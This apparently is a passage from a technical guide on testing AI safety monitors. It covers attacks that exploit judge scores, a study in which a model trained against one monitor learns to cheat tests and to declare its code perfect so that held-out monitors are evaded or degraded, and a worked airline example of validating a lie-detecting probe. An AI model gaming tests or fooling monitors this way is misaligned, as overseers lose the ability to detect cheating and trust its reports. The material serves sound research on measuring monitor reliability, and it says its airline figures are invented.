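With q at 0.22, the chance is 22% for one flagged reply and about 71% for five. But the formula assumes every request has the same precision. If the model never complies with a particular request, all the flagged replies to it are false alarms, and collecting more of them doesn't help. A person therefore needs to read at least some of the flagged replies to each request.

Some attacks also use a judge's scores to decide what to try next, so the judge's mistakes influence which replies the search produces. Schwinn and colleagues suspect that such searches exploit the judge. Human ratings of harm stayed largely flat as the attacks progressed. But the judges' scores didn't rise consistently either, though they should have if the searches were getting better at fooling them. The filter complicates both findings, since it removed low-scoring replies that might have shown progress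 early in a search. The low precision of attacks that make many attempts is therefore better evidence of inflated scores than how the ratings and scores changed during the searches.

### Training against one monitor and testing with another

The same feedback can occur when a developer trains a model by penalising whatever a monitor flags as suspicious. The developer may keep a second monitor out of training, called a held-out monitor, to check later whether the model behaves well or has only learned to avoid being flagged by the first. The held-out monitor is useful only if training against the first monitor doesn't make it less reliable too.

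In experiments from July 2026, researchers tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They gave it programming tasks with a single visible test, which it could pass by writing in the expected answer instead of solving the problem. Its reward was roughly

reward = T − λM,

where T is 1 if the code passed the test and 0 otherwise, M is the monitor's suspicion from 0 to 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ = 1, a cheat that the monitor is sure about earns nothing, but one that it overlooks earns as much as an honest solution. Training therefore rewards the monitor's mistakes along with good behaviour.

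The researchers used six monitors. Four were prompted language models, two based on Claude Haiku 3 and two on the stronger DeepSeek-chat. One of each pair also read the trained model's reasoning. The other two monitors were probes that read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Qwen model as it processed the text. Because the copy was frozen, any loss of accuracy had to come from changes in what the trained model wrote. In each run, the researchers trained the model against one monitor and observed the other five.

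A held-out monitor can fail in two ways. It is evaded if cheating comes to look less suspicious, so that cheats fall below a threshold set before training. It is degraded if it becomes worse at telling cheating from honest work, which the researchers measured as

d′ = (average suspicion of cheats − average suspicion of honest work) / spread of the scores.

A new threshold can restore an evaded monitor only if its scores still separate the two groups, which they don't when d′ is zero.

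Both failures occurred in one run against Claude Haiku 3, in which the model learned to declare hundreds of times that its code was perfect. The weaker language models started giving cheats low suspicion scores, while the probes gave high scores to all code, including honest code. The stronger monitor that also read the reasoning still gave cheats high scores, but its scores for honest code rose too, and its AUROC dropped from 0.996 to 0.810. With the old thresholds, an operator would have received no alarms from some monitors and constant alarms from others, neither of which would have helped find the cheats.

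The average results varied with the monitor used in training:

| Trained against | Apparent effect on the other monitors |
|---|---|
| a probe | the language models became clearly worse at detecting cheats |
| the weaker language model | the probes became worse |
| the stronger language model | most of the others became better |

These comparisons account for a control condition in which the researchers applied no penalty but most monitors still got slightly worse. *The Truth Was Never Gone* described a similar effect, where probes failed after training unrelated to evading them.

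The evidence is preliminary. It comes from a few dozen runs with one model in one environment, and the researchers averaged only over runs in which the model cheated more than 10% of the time at some point. The error bars are wide, and in some cases a monitor they trained against lost less accuracy than one they held out, which they can't explain. The experiments show that holding a monitor out of training doesn't guarantee that it will keep working, but developers can't use them to determine which pairs of monitors are safe to use.

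It is also hard to predict from the monitors' designs whether training against one will help or harm another. A probe and a prompted language model work in very different ways, and the researchers say they couldn't have guessed in advance how training against one would affect the other. A developer would have to check by having people label some of the trained model's outputs and comparing the held-out monitor's accuracy before and after training.

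Feedback can also occur without any training against the monitor. Suppose a developer checks each finished model with a held-out monitor, discards any that fail and starts again until one passes. The monitor flags 90% of cheating models and no honest ones. If 95% of training runs produce a cheating model, then 9.5% of all runs produce a cheating model that passes and 5% produce an honest model. The first model to pass therefore has about a two-in-three chance of being a cheating model, even though the monitor's accuracy has not changed.

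Checking the held-out monitor during training raises the same problem. In the July study, monitors tended to lose accuracy gradually, so a developer who checks several times has a better chance of noticing the decline in time. But each decision to stop, adjust or restart a run because of the monitor's results gives the monitor some influence over the final model. The developer could use one held-out monitor for these decisions and save another for a single test at the end, if people have confirmed that the second one still works on the final model's outputs.

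## A worked test, from the claim to the report

The airline from the opening example now wants to test its detector properly. The airline's numbers in this section are invented, and figures from published work are cited. The detector is a linear probe. After each reply, the system asks the assistant "Was everything in that reply true?", and the probe turns the activations at the end of that question into a score. The airline trained the probe on chats between test staff and the assistant about cancellations, none longer than 50 messages.

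### Writing down the claim

Before collecting any test data, the airline writes down what it hopes to show:

| Part of the claim | What the airline writes |
|---|---|
| Inputs | English-language chats about bookings or luggage, up to 200 messages long |
| Assistant | the current version and its successor, a further-trained copy of the same model |
| False statement | anything in a reply that contradicts the booking system at that moment |
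| Outside the claim | other languages, phone calls, and whether the assistant meant to mislead |
| Required recall | above 0.70 in every domain, judged by the lower end of the 95% interval |
| Allowed false alarms | below 1% of true replies in every domain |

With the last two rows, everyone knows in advance which results would refute the claim. If the airline set these limits after the test, it could always place them just below its worst result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help with chemical or biological weapons, likewise asks developers to state which scores would count as evidence for or against a dangerous capability, and whether they chose those scores before running the test.

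The airline then checks the detector on new chats of the kind it was trained on. The detector catches 94% of 200 false statements and flags none of 500 true replies. If it had failed this check, the airline could not have attributed low scores elsewhere to the unfamiliar domains, because the fault could have been in the probe itself or in the test equipment.

### Six held-out domains

Four of the held-out domains change one thing each, and two change several at once:

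| Domain | What differs from the training chats |
|---|---|
| A | topic: lost luggage |
| B | style: abbreviations and typing errors |
| C | assistant: the successor |
| D | length: 150 to 200 messages |
| E | topic and length: long chats about luggage |
| F | assistant and kind of falsehood: the successor denies having made a change that the customer never requested |

A drop in A, B, C or D has one likely cause. E and F are closer to real use, where several things usually change at once.

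The assistant writes all the replies itself, in a copy of the booking system where the airline can make actions fail. These failures provoke enough false statements for a test, but the rate of false statements in the test can't be used to estimate the rate in ordinary service. Each domain needs both true and false replies to test whether the probe separates them. The airline takes only one reply from each chat, because replies from the same chat tend to succeed or fail together.

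How many replies it needs depends on the precision it wants. The margin of error on a recall is widest when the recall is 0.5, and keeping it within 0.07 then takes

0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 / 0.07)² = 196 false statements.

The airline settles on 200 false statements and 500 true replies in each domain, or 4,200 replies in total.

Before anyone runs the probe on these replies, the airline uses only the training chats to fix the probe's layer, the wording of the follow-up question and the threshold. It does the same for two baselines: a simple classifier that counts words and short phrases, and a prompted monitor based on an unrelated model. For a fair comparison, the monitor gets everything the assistant could see, including the results of the assistant's actions in the booking system.

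### Who grades the replies

Clerks grade randomly drawn replies against the bookings until they have 200 false and 500 true ones for each domain. Two clerks read each reply, and a third decides when they disagree. The replies are shuffled across domains and carry no domain label, and no clerk sees the probe's score. At two minutes per reading, reading all 4,200 replies twice takes 280 hours.

The random draw matters most in domain F, where clerks who graded only flagged replies would never see 114 of the 200 false statements.

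The airline should also report how often the clerks agreed, but raw agreement can flatter them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives an example with 100 items. Two graders both pass 85 and both fail five, and they disagree on the other ten. They agree 90% of the time, but since each passes 90 items, they would agree 82% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa measures the agreement beyond chance:

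kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

Two graders who pass everything agree 100% of the time, and their kappa is undefined because chance would produce the same result.

A purely random sample is wasteful when bad cases are rare. The same book describes 1,000 items, of which 20 are defective. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defects, so a single miss would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. The alternative is to grade 40 routine items, 40 borderline items and as many defects as can be found, up to 40. The results for each group must then be weighted by the group's real size. If there are 950 routine items, each of the 40 graded ones represents almost 24.

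### Results by domain

| Domain | Probe's recall | 95% interval | Word counts | Prompted monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training chats | 0.94 | 0.90–0.97 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| A: topic | 0.92 | 0.87–0.95 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| B: style | 0.90 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| C: assistant | 0.88 | 0.83–0.92 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| D: length | 0.81 | 0.75–0.86 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| E: topic and length | 0.74 | 0.68–0.80 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
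| F: assistant and falsehood | 0.43 | 0.36–0.50 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| False alarms, A to F | 0 of 3,000 | – | 84 of 3,000 | 6 of 3,000 |

A 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated tests. These are Wilson intervals, which can't extend below 0 or above 1. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) recommend them over the usual formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. In their simulations with 100 questions, the usual formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

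The claim fails because the probe's recall in F is far below 0.70 and the lower end of the interval in E is 0.68. The airline may now want to claim only what A to D support, but it would be choosing those limits after seeing the results, so the narrower claim needs to be tested in new domains.

Word counts do almost as well as the probe on the training chats, so a high score there could come from vocabulary alone. On the luggage chats, the probe keeps its recall while the word counter loses 37 points, which shows that the probe uses something beyond vocabulary. In F, the probe catches hardly more than the word counter.

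The single-factor domains help explain the drop in recall in E but not in F. A new topic lowers recall by 0.02 and long chats lower it by 0.13. Together they lower it by 0.20, which is 0.05 more than the sum, but that difference is within the margin of error. In F, recall drops by 0.51, and the new assistant accounts for perhaps 0.06 of that. The rest could come from the new kind of falsehood or from its combination with the new assistant. The airline should have included a domain that changes only the kind of falsehood, because without one it can't tell which.

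The probe and the prompted monitor have the same average recall, 0.78, so an airline that looked only at averages might choose the cheaper probe and miss the monitor's 19-point lead in F. Comparing the probe with two baselines in six domains takes 12 comparisons. If there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level would be 46%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such comparisons, corrects for this across all the comparisons made, including those a user might prefer to leave out.

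The airline should also compare the detectors reply by reply. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this whenever two systems answer the same questions, because some of the noise cancels out. If two equally variable scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing them halves the variance of their difference.

### How uncertain the average is

The probe's average recall of 0.78 has at least three different intervals, depending on the question:

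| Question | Calculation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| What is the average in these six domains? | 0.78 ± 1.96 × √(0.78 × 0.22 / 1,200) | 0.76–0.80 |
| What is the average over all similar domains? | 0.78 ± 2.57 × 0.184 / √6 | 0.59–0.97 |
| What will recall be in one new domain? | 0.78 ± 2.57 × 0.184 × √(1 + 1/6) | 0.27–1.00 |

The first calculation treats the 1,200 false statements as one pool, which gives a margin of about 0.02. The other two treat each domain as a single observation. The six recalls have a standard deviation of 0.184, and the multiplier is 2.57 instead of the usual 1.96 because six observations give only a rough estimate of the spread. The last interval also includes the variation of the new domain, and its upper end is capped at 1, the maximum possible recall, because the calculation gives 1.29.

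*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws a similar distinction. According to the news site ExecutiveGov, it separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The interval from 0.76 to 0.80 is correct for the fixed set. An airline that used it to predict performance on refunds or seat changes would greatly overstate the precision of its prediction.

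For grouped questions, Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which takes into account that scores within a group tend to be alike:

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ over groups of (Σ of (s − s̄) within the group)² )

Here s is the score on one item (1 for a caught falsehood and 0 for a missed one), s̄ is the average score and n is the number of items. On a real reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. In the airline's test, the clustered error is 0.068, almost six times the ordinary error of 0.012.

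Even the clustered error is too small when there are few groups. Adding and subtracting 1.96 clustered errors gives 0.65 to 0.91, noticeably narrower than the interval in the table. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a conventional minimum of about 50 groups for the method. Bowyer and colleagues also found clustered intervals too narrow in small tests and prefer a Bayesian model, which can keep the interval between 0 and 1. With only six domains, though, its result would depend heavily on the airline's assumptions about the spread.

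More replies from the same domains would hardly help. A measure from survey research, the design effect, compares the variance of a clustered sample with that of an independent one of equal size:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

With m = 200 false statements per domain and a correlation ρ of 0.19 between results in the same domain, the design effect is about 39. The 1,200 false statements therefore give about as much information as 30 independent ones for estimating the average over similar domains. Doubling the number in each domain would leave the margin at 0.19, while doubling the number of domains to 12, with the same spread, would reduce it to 0.12. An airline with a fixed budget for grading should prefer 24 domains with 50 false statements each to six with 200, if it can find that many, though it would know less about each one.

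Testing more domains doesn't narrow the prediction interval for a single new domain much, because that interval mainly reflects how much domains really differ. With unlimited domains and the same spread, the margin would still be 0.36.

These calculations assume that recall follows a bell curve across domains, which is doubtful when one of the six values is very low. A cruder estimate avoids this assumption. If the next domain is of the same general kind as these six, each of the seven is equally likely to have the lowest recall, so the new domain has a one-in-seven chance of recall below 0.43.

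Both approaches also assume that the airline's domains are like a random draw from those it will meet. But the airline chose them, and it chose F because it expected trouble. A team will underestimate typical recall if it picks only difficult domains and overestimate it if it picks convenient ones. No formula for the interval corrects this, so the airline should explain how it chose its domains.

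### No false alarms in 3,000 true replies

The usual formula gives a margin of zero when no errors occur, as if the airline had proved that the probe never raises a false alarm. A better approach is to find the highest false-positive rate F that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time:

(1 − F)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so F ≈ 3 / 3,000 = 0.1%.

This limit applies only to the mixture of six domains. Each domain has 500 true replies, so its limit is 0.6%. That is enough to support the claim of less than 1%, but an airline would need 3,000 true replies per domain to show a rate below 0.1% in each.

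The result is even weaker evidence about new domains. Suppose a share x of all similar domains would set off the probe. The chance that six randomly chosen domains all fail to set it off is (1 − x)⁶, which stays above 5% until x reaches about 39%. So even if the probe stays silent in all six, we can't rule out that it would go off in a third of the others.

### Estimating how often the assistant is wrong

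The airline also wants to know how often the assistant makes a false statement in real service after a booking change has failed. There are too many of these replies for the clerks to check, so the airline gives 2,000 of them, along with the bookings, to a language model unrelated to the one the assistant uses. The model marks 240 of the replies (12%) as false.

The clerks grade another 400 replies from the same traffic, drawn at random and without the judge's verdicts:

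| | Judge says false | Judge says true |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks say false | 36 | 4 |
| Clerks say true | 18 | 342 |

The judge's sensitivity, its recall on false statements, is 36 out of 40, or 0.90. Its specificity, the share of true replies it passes, is 342 out of 360, or 0.95. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from epidemiology to correct for both kinds of error:

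corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator subtracts the false-alarm rate the judge would have if every reply were true, and the denominator rescales the result. For the airline, this gives (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.85, or 8.2%.

Because most replies are true, the corrected rate depends heavily on specificity. If specificity were 0.90, the corrected rate would be 0.02 / 0.80, or 2.5%. At 0.88 it would be zero, and below that it would be negative. A judge's specificity can easily change by 0.05 when the assistant's style changes, so an airline that reused last year's specificity could report more than three times the true rate.

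The 400 replies also give a direct estimate, because the clerks found 40 false statements, or 10%. Prediction-powered inference combines the two sources. It starts from the human result and adjusts it by how unusual the human sample looks to the judge:

estimate = clerks' rate on the 400 + λ × (judge's rate on the 2,000 − judge's rate on the 400)

The judge marked 13.5% of the 400 as false (54 statements), compared with 12% of the 2,000. The sample therefore probably contained slightly more false statements than usual. The factor λ sets how much weight the judge gets. With λ = 0.6, close to the value that minimises the variance here, the estimate is 0.10 + 0.6 × (0.12 − 0.135), or 9.1%.

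| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 12.0% | 10.6–13.5% |
| Clerks alone, 400 replies | 10.0% | 7.4–13.3% |
| Corrected for sensitivity and specificity | 8.2% | 5.1–11.5% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 9.1% | 7.0–11.2% |

The judge's own interval is the narrowest and the least trustworthy, since it doesn't account for the judge's mistakes. The correction gives a slightly wider interval than the clerks' labels alone, so on this traffic the judge's 2,000 verdicts added no precision. Lee and colleagues found the same for all seven judges they tested on a large collection of human preferences between chatbot answers. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to improve on human labels alone.

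Their correction has the advantage that it still works when the share of false replies changes, as long as the judge's error rates don't. Suppose that next year only 3% of these replies are false and the judge makes each kind of error at the same rate as before. It will then flag 7.55% of replies, and the correction with the old figures gives exactly 3%. Prediction-powered inference with the old 400 replies gives 6.4%, because it relies on the old sample still representing the traffic. With fresh human labels from the current traffic, prediction-powered inference is the better choice.

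Neither method makes up for a poor judge. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, summarises a judge's quality as J, the denominator of the correction. A judge that guesses has a J of 0, and a small J magnifies any error in the numerator. In one of Fiedler's tests, on biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Correcting both models' scores with one shared sensitivity and specificity put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded any Gemma lead. Correcting each model's score separately gave an interval more than 100 points wide. Prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval excluded the true value.

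The airline should therefore have clerks check the judge separately on the current assistant and its successor before comparing the two assistants. The airline was also right not to use the judge's labels to measure recall. The judge labelled 54 of the 400 sampled replies false, but 18 of those were true. Even a perfect detector would have flagged only the other 36 of the 54, giving it a measured recall of 0.67.

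### What to disclose about the graders

STREAM has 28 criteria, several of them about graders. It covers chemical and biological benchmarks, but its questions about grading also suit a safety detector. The airline could answer them like this:

| What STREAM asks for | The airline's answer |
|---|---|
| Human graders' qualifications, affiliation, number and recruitment | eight booking clerks employed by the airline, chosen by lot from those who had not worked on the detector |
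| Blinding, graders per item, handling of disagreements | no access to scores or verdicts; two per reply; a third decides |
| Agreement between graders | kappa of 0.84 |
| Model used as a grader, and any changes to it | name and version; no further training |
| Grading prompt and number of verdicts per item | prompt printed in full; one verdict |
| Comparison of the model grader with people | 400 random replies; sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.95 |
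| Uncertainty and number of runs | intervals by reply and by domain; one run |
| Results that would have refuted the claim | recall and false-alarm limits, set in advance; two domains failed on recall |

McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM covers the quality of reporting, so a report on a badly flawed test can still comply. A developer who never compared a model grader with people can get full credit on the criterion for that comparison by briefly explaining why. Developers are also expected to report which model did the grading, but it doesn't have to be unrelated to the model under test. Readers can see from the report whether the two are related and judge for themselves whether that is a problem.

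Other guidance fills some of the gaps. Miller suggests printing the number of groups beside the number of questions, so the airline would print "4,200 replies, six domains". Fiedler asks researchers to report the size of the human-labelled sample, whether they used one correction for several models, and intervals for sensitivity, specificity and J. Official guidance is still new. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST announced a draft and invited comments on it until March 31, 2026. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, has published a best-practice document on automated tests and notes that a language model often grades them.

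### An independent firm and an independent grader

Readers of the airline's report may object that its own clerks did the grading. But an organisation can be independent of the airline without having an independent grader, and the reverse is also possible:

| | Grader's mistakes unrelated to the detector's | Grader shares the detector's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| The airline runs the test | its clerks check the bookings | the assistant's own model judges the replies |
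| An outside firm runs the test | the firm's staff check the bookings | the firm uses a judge built on the assistant's model |

Organisational independence protects against the airline's interest in a good result. Even if the clerks labelled every reply correctly, a manager could drop domain F from the report, which would raise the average recall from 0.78 to 0.85. An outside firm that held the data and published every domain would prevent this. STREAM has several rules for the same purpose. Reports must disclose the graders' affiliations and, if the developer created a test with someone else, the developer's role. A developer that withholds sensitive details should show them to an independent party and include that party's statement in the report.

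In July 2026, NIST announced a programme in which it tests models on data that their developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. This provides a form of organisational independence, because the developer doesn't do the scoring. It also keeps the test questions out of the training data, but the answer key could still be wrong.

An auditor's contract or reputation also doesn't show whether its judge fails on the same replies as the detector. The airline could hire a firm to choose the domains, keep the data and publish the results, but the airline's own clerks might still be the best people to label the replies.
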